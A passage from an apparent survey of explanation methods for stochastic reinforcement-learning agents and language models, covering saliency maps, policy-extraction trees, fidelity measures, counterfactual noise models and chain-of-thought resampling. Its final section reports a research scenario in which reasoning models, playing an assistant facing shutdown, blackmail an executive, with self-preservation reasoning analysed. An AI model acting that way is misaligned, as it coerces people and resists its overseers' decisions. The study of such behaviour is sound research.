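When the input is an image, attribution usually takes the form of a saliency map, which highlights the regions that most affect the output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small region of the screen and measure how much the policy's logits change:

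saliency = ½ × sum over actions of (logit before − logit after)².

They repeat this across the screen in steps of five pixels. They make a separate map for the critic by using its value estimate in place of the logits. In their A3C agents, the regions that most affected the actor were generally very different from those that most affected the critic. In Breakout, for example, the critic's map highlighted the left edge of the brick wall when the agent began to tunnel through it.

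Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities. This is probably because probabilities barely change when the policy almost always picks the same action. If blurring changes three logits from (10, 0, 0) to (8, 0, 0), the probability of the first action falls only from 99.99% to 99.93%. If it changes them from (2, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0), the probability falls from 79% to 33%. The saliency is 2 in both cases, but only the second change would be visible in the agent's behaviour.

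Logits can also change without changing the policy. Adding 2 to all three gives a saliency of 6 but leaves every probability the same. Because a soft-optimal agent's log-probabilities reflect Q-values divided by α, the same change in Q-values gives 25 times as much saliency at α = 1 as at α = 5. For a high-entropy policy, it would be better to use the KL divergence between the action distributions before and after the blur. The KL divergence is unaffected by adding the same amount to every logit, and it also works for Gaussians, where it reflects changes in both the mean and the spread.

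The choice of output affects even which saliency method seems best. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods on DQN agents in four games. They gradually uncovered a completely obscured screen, most salient pixels first, and tracked how quickly the output for the agent's original action recovered. The methods' performance differed considerably depending on whether that output was the Q-value or the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the state's overall value. A DQN agent has one original action in each state, but for a sampled policy the test would depend on which action the agent drew. Tracking the KL divergence from the original distribution would also avoid this dependence.

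### Decision trees

A decision tree chooses an action by applying a series of simple tests, such as whether the gap ahead is under 20 metres. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains such a tree to imitate a neural network. VIPER first runs the original agent and records its states and actions. It then trains a tree on this data, runs the tree, and records the action the original agent would take in each state the tree reaches. It adds these records to the training data and repeats the cycle. The tree thus learns to recover from situations that only its own mistakes lead to.

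VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to

V(s) − min Q(s,a),

which is how much the agent would lose by taking the worst action. For an agent that always takes its best action, this equals the HIGHLIGHTS score, so it also copes well with states like C, which have several good actions.

For agents without a critic, Bastani and colleagues use log π(a|s) as the Q-value, citing maximum-entropy theory. As derived earlier, this gives soft Q-values divided by α, up to a constant in each state. Dividing by α scales all the weights equally, so it has no effect here, but the entropy bonuses change the weights' relative sizes. At the start of Zhang and colleagues' two-step problem, the log-probabilities of the two halves differ by only 0.3, although the choice is worth 2 points. In the state where the agent has to be precise, they differ by 21. A tree trained with these weights would hardly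 learn from the first decision. With an SAC actor, the weight would be infinite everywhere, just as the log-probability proxy for safety margins is.

VIPER's training data contain one action per state, and the tree outputs one action per state, even if the original policy is stochastic. In the lorry state at α = 5, a successful tree would always output the agent's most probable action, which is to keep its lane. Someone reading the tree would conclude that the car never changes lane there.

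The trees scored almost as well as the networks, or equally well:

| Task | Original agent | Tree | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

Without the weighting, a tree needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong. But few people could read even 769 nodes. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) points out that the cart-pole result used an easier version of the task, with 200 steps instead of 500. On the longer version, VIPER scored 480 and a similar tree without the weighting scored 476. The paper also states that VIPER can't be applied to continuous environments, although Bastani and colleagues extracted a regression tree from a PPO agent for HalfCheetah, which has continuous actions.

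VIPER was designed mainly to make policies small enough to verify. Using a theorem prover on the simplified Pong game, Bastani and colleagues found that the tree could miss the ball near the edge of the screen. They corrected the tree and proved that it never loses. Such a proof covers only the tree, so if the original agent samples its actions, it may still make a fatal move that the tree never makes.

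However, a tree can represent a distribution. If the training data contain sampled actions, each leaf can store how often each action occurred and output those frequencies instead of the most common action. VIPER's weights depend only on the state, so they wouldn't bias the action frequencies within a state. For SAC, each leaf could store the mean and spread of the actions.

### Linear rules

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, turn Shapley values into a policy. They compute the Shapley values of all the features in each recorded state and sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions. They then find points on the boundary between clusters, look up the states these points came from, and fit a straight line or plane through those states. For a PPO agent that balances a pole on a cart, the result is

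f = −0.193x − 0.523ẋ − θ − θ̇ + 0.0014,

where x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle, and a dot marks a speed. If f is positive, the rule pushes the cart left, and otherwise right. If the pole leans to the right, for instance, θ is positive, f tends to be negative, and the cart moves right to get back under the pole.

Li and colleagues tested rules from DQN, PPO and A2C (a relative of A3C) agents over ten episodes each. All three rules reached the maximum score of 500 on the cart-pole task. On MountainCar, where a car must build momentum to climb a hill, the PPO and A2C rules outperformed the original agents, while the DQN rule did slightly worse. The scores of all three rules varied less than those of the originals. For PPO and A2C, this may be because the rules are deterministic. If so, part of the improvement comes from removing randomness that a faithful copy would have kept.

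The loss is greatest near the boundary. Li and colleagues describe a boundary point as one where the policy is equally likely to choose either action, so a stochastic agent's entropy is highest there. The rule instead switches abruptly from always pushing left to always pushing right. Passing f through a logistic curve, with a steepness fitted to the recorded actions, would restore a gradual change but require one extra number. The method doesn't handle continuous actions, which Li and colleagues leave to future work.

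*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) handles continuous actions. Its method divides the state space into Voronoi regions, each containing the states closer to its own reference point than to any other, and gives each region its own linear formula for the action. The method starts with one region, fits its formula to recorded actions, and uses the original agent's critic to rate the actions the formula gives. It then adds new regions where the ratings are lowest and refits all the formulas.

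They compared this with a version that places new regions at random, over 20 runs each:

| Environment | Original agent's return | Return, critic-driven | Return, random | Regions, critic-driven | Regions, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

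The critic helps mainly by letting the copy use far fewer regions. On the walking robot, both versions lose much of the original performance. The simplest copies are easy to read. In one three-region copy for MountainCar, the formula for the force at the bottom of the valley is −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567, where x is the car's position and v is its velocity. At x = −0.573, the copy pushes left with a force of 0.51 if the car is still, but right with a force of 0.29 if the car is already moving right at 0.02. The copy thus backs up the opposite slope first and then accelerates.

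However, a low critic rating doesn't always mean the copy chose badly. If a crash is unavoidable, every action has a low value, and the method may add a region there even though the copy's action is as good as any other. Subtracting the critic's rating of the original agent's action from its rating of the copy's action would isolate the loss the copy causes.

The original agents in this study were trained with TD3, which has a deterministic actor, so the copies had no spread to reproduce. Fitting the same formulas to sampled SAC actions by minimising the squared error would give only the average action in each region. Copying the distribution would require a second formula for the spread in each region, and the fit would have to maximise the likelihood of the sampled actions. Deproost and colleagues' use of the critic would also need care with SAC, because soft Q-values include entropy bonuses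 and could lead the method to add regions where the copy loses those bonuses but no reward.

### Agreement and better measures of fidelity

A natural test of a copy is how often it chooses the same action as the agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind, the "activation rate", for policies written as logical rules. It is the share of the agent's actions that the rules also imply, calculated separately for each action. One of the paper's agents is a DQN that drives through an intersection by speeding up, slowing down or holding its speed.

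For an agent that samples its actions, agreement rewards the wrong copy. Suppose the agent chooses among five actions with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A perfect copy samples from the same distribution independently, so the two agree with a probability of

0.4² + 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.28.

A copy that always takes the first action agrees with the agent 40% of the time. No copy can do better, because agreement is an average of the agent's action probabilities, weighted by the copy's, and an average can't exceed its largest value. Selecting copies by agreement therefore favours those that remove all the randomness.

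Another weakness of the activation rate is that it would be 100% if the rules permitted every action in every state. The procedure that learns the rules discourages this by treating each recorded action as the only correct one in its state. But an agent that samples its actions takes different ones in the same state, so no set of rules can meet this requirement for every recorded action.

Log-likelihood, the average log-probability that the copy gives to the agent's actions, is a better score. A copy scores lower than a perfect copy by the KL divergence from the agent's distribution to the copy's. Menkes and colleagues also use log-likelihood to score behaviour summaries.

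| Copy | Agreement | Average log-likelihood | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the agent | 28% | −1.42 | 0 |
| All five actions equally likely | 20% | −1.61 | 0.19 |
| First action 96%, the others 1% each | 39% | −2.78 | 1.36 |
| Always the first action | 40% | −∞ | ∞ |

The two measures rank the imperfect copies in opposite orders. A uniform copy misses the agent's preferences, but it is much closer to the agent's behaviour than a copy that nearly always takes the first action.

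Squared error has the same flaw for continuous actions. If the agent steers with a standard deviation of 0.3, a copy that always outputs the mean has an average squared error of 0.09, while a copy that samples independently from the agent's exact distribution has 0.18. Log-likelihood works here as well, as long as the copy outputs a density and describes actions in the same units as the agent. An investigator who has the agent's network can compute the KL divergence directly, which is less noisy than scoring sampled actions.

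A copy can fail badly even when its KL divergence from the original policy is small, because the divergence is averaged over states. Bastani and colleagues prove a similar point about agreement using a deterministic agent. The agent walks left along a chain of states and turns off just before the end to collect a large reward. One copy always goes left, so it matches the agent everywhere except at the turn, but it earns nothing. Another always goes right, which the agent almost never does, and earns nearly as much as the agent because the other end has a slightly smaller reward. Similarly, one badly copied state can determine how well a copy of a stochastic agent performs while barely changing the average divergence.

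Small errors also accumulate. Log-probabilities add up over a run, so a divergence of 0.01 nats per step becomes 10 nats over 1,000 steps, and one recording is then usually enough to tell the agent from the copy. The copy may also drift into states that the agent never visits, where nobody has compared the two.

The investigator should therefore also run the copy and compare the whole distribution of its returns, and the states it visits, with the agent's. Similar returns aren't enough. Li and colleagues' three cart-pole rules all score 500, but the rule from DQN weights the cart's position more than twice as heavily as the rule from PPO. Comparing two separate batches of the agent's own runs provides a baseline, since even a perfect copy will differ from the agent by about as much as those batches differ from each other.

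If the developers execute the mean action in practice, the copy should imitate that action, and a deterministic tree or formula loses nothing by omitting the spread of the policy's actions. Agreement is then a reasonable score for discrete actions, and squared error for continuous ones, but the copy's returns and visited states still need to be compared with the policy's.

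## Asking what a randomised agent would have done otherwise

After the motorway car moves towards the lorry, a passenger might ask whether it would have done so if the gap had been seven metres wider. Such questions are called counterfactual because they concern something that didn't happen. Saulières notes that methods for answering them are under-represented in explainable reinforcement learning.

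If the policy is deterministic, the single action it gives in the changed state is the answer. A stochastic policy gives a distribution, such as a 25% chance of moving right where it used to be 14%. That fully answers a question about what the car tends to do, but the passenger asked about one occasion, on which the program had drawn a particular random number. In the changed state, we can let the program draw a new number or make it reuse the old one. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes the distribution under fresh noise as forward-looking and the one that keeps the noise of a past event as retrospective.

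### Keeping the noise of an SAC agent

Before squashing, an SAC actor's command is the mean plus the spread times the noise. Suppose the mean was 0.2, the spread was 0.5 and the command was 0.7. The noise must then have been (0.7 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1. In the changed state, the mean is −0.1 and the spread is 0.3, so the same noise gives

−0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.2.

If positive numbers mean right, the car would still have steered right on this occasion, but less sharply. Someone who looked only at the mean would conclude that it would have steered left. With fresh noise, it would steer left 63% of the time and right 37%.

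Squashing doesn't change the method, because we can undo the tanh function before solving for the noise. This becomes inaccurate near the limits. A command logged as 1.000 could have come from any value above about 4.1 before squashing, so developers should log the noise itself.

The calculation assumes that the program adds the noise in both states. Because the noise is symmetrical, a program that added it in the original state and subtracted it in the changed one would have the same policy, but the answer would be −0.4.

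### Three answers from one policy

The same problem arises with discrete actions. Suppose an agent takes action 1 with probability 0.6 and action 2 with probability 0.4. In the changed state, it takes action 1 with probability 0.4 and action 2 with probability 0.6. We saw the agent take action 1 in the original state. How likely is it that the agent would have taken action 2 in the changed state?

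Suppose an agent takes action 1 with probability 0.6 in the original state and 0.4 in a changed one, and otherwise takes action 2. We saw it take action 1 in the original state, and we want the probability that it would have taken action 2 in the changed state. With fresh noise, this probability is 0.6. If we keep the original noise, it depends on how the program uses that noise. Suppose the program draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and takes action 1 if U is below a threshold, which is 0.6 in the original state and 0.4 in the changed one. Since we saw action 1, U was below 0.6. The action changes only if U was between 0.4 and 0.6, which has a probability of one third. If the program instead compares 1 − U with the threshold in the changed state, every U below 0.6 leads to action 2, so the probability is 1.

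| Noise in the changed state | Action 2, if we saw action 1 | Action 2, if we saw action 2 | Action 2 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh number | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Same number, shared threshold rule | 33% | 100% | 60% |
| Same number, reversed | 100% | 0% | 60% |

All three programs have the same policy, as the last column shows. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, call these ways of linking two random outcomes independent, comonotonic and countermonotonic. The probabilities limit the answer to between one third and 1. Action 2 has to occur 60% of the time in the changed state, and the occasions on which the agent originally took action 2 can supply at most 40 percentage points. The other 20 must come from the 60 points on which it took action 1, which gives the lower limit of one third. No number of recorded visits to the two states would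 narrow this range.

Ordinary code can produce the reversed case. Some samplers sort the actions by probability before comparing U with the thresholds. Any U below 0.6 then selects the action at the top of the list, which is action 1 in the original state and action 2 in the changed one.

If the software logged its seed, we can find out what the agent would have done by rerunning the sampling code in the changed state with the same random number. This is useful for investigating an incident but less useful for explaining a policy, because a developer could change the answer from 1 to one third by no longer sorting the actions, even though the agent would behave exactly as before. A passenger who wants to know how the car drives should therefore get the fresh-noise probabilities.

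### The Gumbel-max model

If there is no log, or the random process isn't software, as with the course of a patient's illness, we have to assume a mechanism. Oberst and Sontag show that the threshold rule is a poor default when there are more than two outcomes, because its answers depend on the order in which we list them. In their example, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, which a different action changes to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. We observed outcome 2. If we list the outcomes in numerical order, the rule implies that the different action would certainly have led to outcome 3, but if we swap the last two, it implies outcome 4 with equal certainty. The first answer is especially odd, because the different action makes outcome 3 less probable and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged.

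To exclude such answers, they propose a condition called counterfactual stability, which allows the outcome to switch only to one that has become more likely relative to the observed outcome. If we observed outcome i, and the change multiplies i's probability by at least as much as j's, then the counterfactual outcome can't be j.

The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each outcome k its own noise value, g_k = −log(−log u_k), where u_k is uniform between 0 and 1, and selects the outcome with the largest

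log p_k + g_k.

This reproduces the probabilities p_k exactly. For the counterfactual, we keep the noise values and replace the probabilities. The winner can change only if another action's log-probability has risen relative to the winner's. If nobody logged the noise, we draw many sets of noise values that would have produced the observed outcome and average over them. In the two-action example, the model gives one third, as the shared threshold does.

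Some software does draw discrete actions this way, so the model describes how that software samples rather than assuming it. The model requires discrete outcomes, so it doesn't apply to an SAC agent with continuous steering. Oberst and Sontag use it for changes in the environment's state, as does *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021). *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also applies it to the agents' own actions, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies it to generated text.

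Oberst and Sontag tested the model on simulated patients with sepsis. They trained a treatment policy on 1,000 recorded patients but hid glucose levels and diabetes status. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the simulated doctors' policy, although it was really much worse. The counterfactual estimate was just as optimistic, but it also identified the patients who had died and whom the new policy would supposedly have saved, about 10% of the total. One of their records showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The counterfactuals were therefore useful for choosing which records a doctor should check, even though they were wrong about what would have happened.

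### Objections to Gumbel-max

Data can't confirm the Gumbel-max model, because other mechanisms produce the same probabilities. Oberst and Sontag accepted this and left open whether any other general model satisfies counterfactual stability. Haugh and Singal showed that others do. According to *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Gumbel-max is the only option if we also assume that the process adds independent noise to a fixed score for each outcome and picks the highest, but this assumption can't be tested from outside either.

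Stability can also permit answers we know to be wrong. In an example from Haugh and Singal, untreated patients have a bad, better or best outcome with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With treatment, these become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose doctors know the treatment never harms anyone, and an untreated patient had the "better" outcome. Treatment could not have made that patient's outcome "bad", but stability allows it because the probability of "better" fell while that of "bad" stayed the same. The Gumbel-max formula gives it a probability of 6%.

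Another objection is that the model changes outcomes more often than necessary. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, derive the probability that the outcome stays at i when the probabilities change from p to q. As a joint probability with having observed i, it is

1 / (1 + sum over the other outcomes j of max(p_j/p_i, q_j/q_i)).

Suppose there is a lorry to the right of the motorway car, so the car keeps its lane with 50% probability, moves left with 40% and moves right with 10%. If the lorry were on the left, the probabilities of moving left and right would swap. The car kept its lane. What would it have done if the lorry had been on the left?

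| Assumed mechanism | Keep lane | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Gumbel-max | 77% | 0% | 23% |
| Threshold, listed as keep, left, right | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Threshold, listed as left, keep, right | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The probability of keeping the lane is the same in both states, so the action need not change, but under Gumbel-max it changes 23% of the time. Lorberbom and colleagues also prove that no single mechanism avoids unnecessary changes for every pair of distributions over three outcomes. They suggest training a mechanism for the specific questions it will be used to answer, for example to make estimates of a treatment's effect less noisy.

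A more cautious approach is to report the range of answers across all the mechanisms that fit the data. Haugh and Singal did this for simulated breast cancer patients whose insurer had refused to pay for scans. For a patient whose cancer was still undiagnosed when she died, the probability that scans would have saved her was above 0.85 under every mechanism. For one who died despite late treatment, the range was wide and began near zero. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) warns that such ranges often run from 0 to 1 and widen over several steps, so it adds assumptions to narrow them.

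*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. Its method looks for the fewest changes to an agent's past actions that would have led to a better result, and scores each set of changes by its worst case across the compatible mechanisms. In Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, these changes scored 34.6 on average, while those found with Gumbel-max scored −4.8. Gumbel-max also often underestimated how many actions had to change. The comparison favours the paper's method, which optimises the worst case directly, but it shows that advice based on Gumbel-max can fail if the real mechanism is different. The framework treats policies as deterministic and models only the environment's noise, although the agent it analysed picked a random action half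 the time.

### Reusing noise to compare runs

Shared noise is useful in practice however these disputes are resolved. When we compare two groups of rollouts, such as those with and without random actions, much of the difference between any two runs is luck. Using the same random numbers for both runs in a pair cancels some of that luck without changing the expected difference.

Earlier, 100 rollouts per group with success rates of 50% and 40% gave an interval of ±14 percentage points. Suppose that with shared noise, the random actions turn a success into a failure in 10% of pairs and never do the reverse. The interval then shrinks to ±6 points. This is the best case. The two runs reach different states, so the same random number soon has different effects, which reduces the benefit of sharing noise. The program should assign a separate random number to each purpose at each step. Otherwise,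 one extra draw in one run shifts all the later numbers, and the noise is no longer shared.

### The smallest change that alters the action

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches for the smallest change of state that leads to a different action, rather than asking about one particular change. The user describes the state as a list of factors. Changing a number by one counts as one unit of distance, and so does replacing one category with another. The program searches outwards from the actual state. The robustness region consists of the states where the agent still takes the same action and that connect to the actual state through other such states. The minimal counterfactuals are the closest states where the agent takes a different action.

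They tested this on a simulated taxi with 500 possible states. In a state where the taxi should pick up a passenger, the region for a trained agent contained only three states, which differed in the passenger's destination, the only feature irrelevant to the pickup. In a state where the taxi should drive south, the region grew from one state halfway through training, when the agent drove north by mistake, to 125 states at the end. We therefore can't judge an agent's skill from the size of a region without knowing what kind of action the region concerns.

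STACHE assumes a deterministic policy. An agent that samples its actions can choose a different one in the same state, so the smallest change needed to produce a different action is zero. At α = 5, a car that has kept its lane in the lorry state does something else on 53% of repeat visits. Even if an agent takes its usual action 90% of the time in every state, sampling one action in each of a state's six neighbours has a 47% chance of producing at least one false counterfactual.

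The program could use the most probable action instead, but for a high-entropy agent this exaggerates small changes in behaviour and misses larger ones. In the lorry state, raising the Q-value of moving left by slightly more than 1 point makes it the most probable action, but its probability rises only from 39% to 43% and the car drives much as before. Suppose instead that every extra metre between the car and the lorry adds half a point to the Q-value of moving right. Moving right becomes the most probable action only after 12 extra metres, although its probability has already risen from 14% to 25% after seven.

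For a stochastic policy, a better approach is to search for the smallest change that moves the distribution by a stated amount. For example, the car would move right at least a quarter of the time if the gap were seven metres wider. A more general criterion is a minimum KL divergence from the original distribution. STACHE's outward search would work with either criterion. The program should read the probabilities directly from the network, because estimating just one to within 5 percentage points by sampling can take almost 400 samples per state.

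Probabilities would also help to interpret small regions. Elashkin and Grumberg found a state in a grid world where a PPO agent's region contained only two states, which they interpret as a lack of confidence. However, the agent might give its actions nearly equal probabilities, or it might go from a 99% chance of moving forward to a 99% chance of turning after moving one square. The region would be equally small in both cases, but the entropy would be high only if the probabilities were nearly equal.

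### Changes that the agent can reach

A small change to the description of a state may be impossible in practice. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) therefore searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the agent would take the action the user asked about. It scores each sequence on its length, on how likely the agent is to take those actions, and on how reliably the sequence leads to the desired action. It measures reliability by repeating the sequence ten times in the simulator and counting the successes.

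RACCER thus allows for randomness in the environment but treats the agent as deterministic, and its tests used DQN agents. It estimates an action's probability by applying the exponential formula to the Q-values with a temperature of 1. For the motorway car at α = 5, this would give 73% for keeping the lane and 0.2% for moving right, but the true figures are 47% and 14%. For a discrete-action SAC agent, the program should use the policy's own probabilities. It should also measure reliability as the average probability of the desired action at the end of the sequence, because sampling that action would add noise to a count based on only ten runs.

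Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which trains a network to turn a state where the agent takes one action into a similar-looking state where it takes another. In two grid worlds, RACCER's states always led to the desired action, because RACCER discards any that don't. GANterfactual-RL's states did so 58% and 46% of the time. RACCER found no answer in about a fifth to a quarter of cases, mostly because a trained agent would never take the action in question.

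Sampled actions would also cause a problem for GANterfactual-RL, which learns from states grouped by the action the agent took. At α = 5, the lorry state would end up in all three groups.

In a user study, 63 people who had seen RACCER's explanations predicted the agents' actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for 58 people who had seen GANterfactual-RL's (p = 0.02). The RACCER group was no better than the other at choosing between two agents with different priorities. Each prediction had one correct answer, so the study doesn't show whether such explanations help people to predict a distribution over actions.

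*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) added two faster versions of RACCER, one of which changes the agent's past actions instead of its future ones. The paper applied all the methods to a PPO agent that moves bicycles between five hire stations. Every method found a counterfactual for 99% of the states. The three versions of RACCER took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation. GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond after more than half a day of training, but 18% of the states it generated were impossible, such as a station holding more bicycles than it had room for.

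In this test, any change of action counted as a success. An action consisted of two stations and a number of bicycles, with about 250 possible combinations. With a stochastic agent, a program that sampled the agent's actions would often find a "counterfactual" without changing anything, so the 99% would mean little.

### Forcing the other action

We can also keep the state fixed and change the action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduced COViz, which forces the agent to take its second-best action once and then lets it follow its policy for several more steps. Viewers see the resulting path next to the one the agent actually took.

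Amitai and colleagues trained three simulated cars to prioritise different things, such as speed or keeping to the right-hand lane, and asked people to work out what each car prioritised. The table shows the average share of correct answers in two studies.

| Explanation | 115 participants | 49 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the car only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Breakdown of expected reward | 45% | 48% |
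| COViz and breakdown together | 64% | 63% |

The combination clearly helped, although 53% of the people who tried all three kinds of explanation ranked it last. It is less clear that COViz works on its own. Amitai and colleagues report that it beat random guessing, but their sample question offers two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

They also point out that an agent can often undo a single forced action. When they selected states with large gaps between Q-values, the cars returned to their original path so quickly that the two videos were almost identical. They instead selected states by how much the value differed at the ends of the two paths, and suggest forcing a whole sequence of actions in future work.

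The cars were a type of DQN agent. If they had sampled their actions, the two paths would have differed even without a forced action. Viewers might then think the forced action caused a difference that was due to chance. Using the same noise in both runs after the forced action reduces this problem, but each video still shows only one possible future, so viewers would again need several continuations and a percentage from many rollouts.

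### When both actions were about equally likely

COViz contrasts the chosen action with the second-best because that is the most likely alternative. A high-entropy agent may choose that alternative almost as often. Suppose the car keeps its lane in the lorry state and the passenger asks why it didn't move left. Keeping the lane had a probability of 47% and a Q-value of 95, while moving left had a probability of 39% and a Q-value of 94. Even if a chance event can have a contrastive explanation, it would be misleading to present the one-point difference in Q-values as the reason. The passenger should instead be told that the car often takes either action in this situation, and that a random draw decided this time.

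The passenger can still learn why moving right was less likely than keeping the lane or moving left, and what would have made those two actions unequally likely. For example, a slow van ahead that lowered the Q-value of keeping the lane from 95 to 90 would have reduced that action's probability to 25% and raised the probability of moving left to 55%.

An investigator should read the actions' probabilities from the network before saying that two actions were equally likely. Estimated from 100 recorded visits, the 8-point difference between keeping the lane and moving left has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the less likely action could easily appear more often in the recordings.

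A choice can matter even when the agent gives its options similar probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' two-step problem, the first choice is almost even, although it decides whether the agent wins or loses a point. It would therefore be false to say that the choice made no difference, even though the agent could easily have chosen the other action.

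## Language models as stochastic policies

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A program outside the model usually divides these logits by a sampling temperature T, so each token's probability is proportional to exp(logit/T). The program then draws one token at random from this distribution and adds it to the text, which becomes the next state. A soft-optimal agent's policy has the same form, but a language model first learns its logits by predicting human text, so we can't read them as soft Q-values.

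The actions people care about usually take many tokens. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, point out that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so that token's probability doesn't show how likely each move is. They asked three Gemini models, 1,024 times each, to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit a preference. An attacker who targets the least-inspected server would succeed 75% of the time if the choices were uniform, but the success rate was 96.6% against one model and 99.9% against the other two. A model's stated intention to choose at random is therefore poor evidence of its action distribution, so an investigator has to run the model many times and count how often it takes each action.

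### Why one chain of thought is too little evidence

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) argues that most work on interpreting these models is flawed because it studies a single chain, although the model defines a distribution over many. A reason given in one chain may be missing from the next, and a sentence that looks decisive may come after the outcome is settled. For example, when a model had to decide whether to interview a job candidate, it answered "no" 99% of the time when its chain included the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no". But writing that sentence hardly changed the probability of a "no", because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

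Their remedy is resampling. The investigator keeps the text up to a chosen sentence, has the model continue from there many times, and counts the outcomes. This is easier with a language model than with a robot, because the text is the whole state and there is no simulator to restore. Each continuation uses fresh noise, unlike a Gumbel-max counterfactual, which reuses the original noise.

Several of the same researchers had already used resampling to measure how much a sentence matters. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, generate 100 continuations that include a sentence S and 100 that start just before it, so that the model may write something else. From the second group they keep only the continuations whose replacement sentence differs in meaning from S. They judge this with a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. The counterfactual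 importance of S is the KL divergence

D( outcomes with a different sentence ‖ outcomes with S ).

If a model answers correctly in 50% of the continuations without S and 80% of those with it, the importance of S is 0.22 nats.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to one 14-billion-parameter model and ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They analysed one correct and one incorrect chain per problem. The chains averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that made a plan, or expressed doubt and backtracked, had the highest counterfactual importance. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, gave the highest scores to calculations. A calculation may supply a number needed for the answer, but resampling scores the plan higher because the model will often do that calculation anyway once it has a plan.

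Bogdan and colleagues also used the network's attention to identify important sentences, by measuring which sentences receive attention from later text and by blocking that attention. The results had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those from resampling. They consider this substantial, given the noise and the different kinds of influence involved, but it is too weak for attention to replace resampling.

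### Ideas that come back

Replacing a sentence once may not remove its idea, because the model can express the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, which is the number of times one has to resample before its content stops reappearing. They resample from the sentence's position and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they add one to the count and resample from the match. They stop when no close match appears.

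Counterfactual++ importance uses the same KL divergence as before, but the comparison group contains only continuations in which nothing similar to S ever appears. It estimates the effect of removing an idea from the rest of the chain, whereas counterfactual importance estimates the effect of removing one sentence.

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm. Alex reads in the company's emails that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Four reasoning models each produced 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail, and the researchers ran 100 rollouts for every sentence in them. Another language model classified the sentences by function and sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

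Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. If the probability of blackmail were 50%, that would be a change of two to four percentage points. Sentences stating plans, such as a proposal to email Kyle a threat, scored higher. The simpler counterfactual importance was about the same for every kind of sentence, so this ranking depends on using counterfactual++.

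That measure probably exaggerates the effect of plans. Suppose 60 of 100 continuations end in blackmail, and a plan to blackmail appears in 57 of those and in 3 of the other 40. If we keep only the 40 continuations without such a plan, 3 end in blackmail, so removing the plan seems to cut the rate from 60% to 7.5%. But we would get the same numbers if some other sentence had determined the outcome and the plan merely followed from it.

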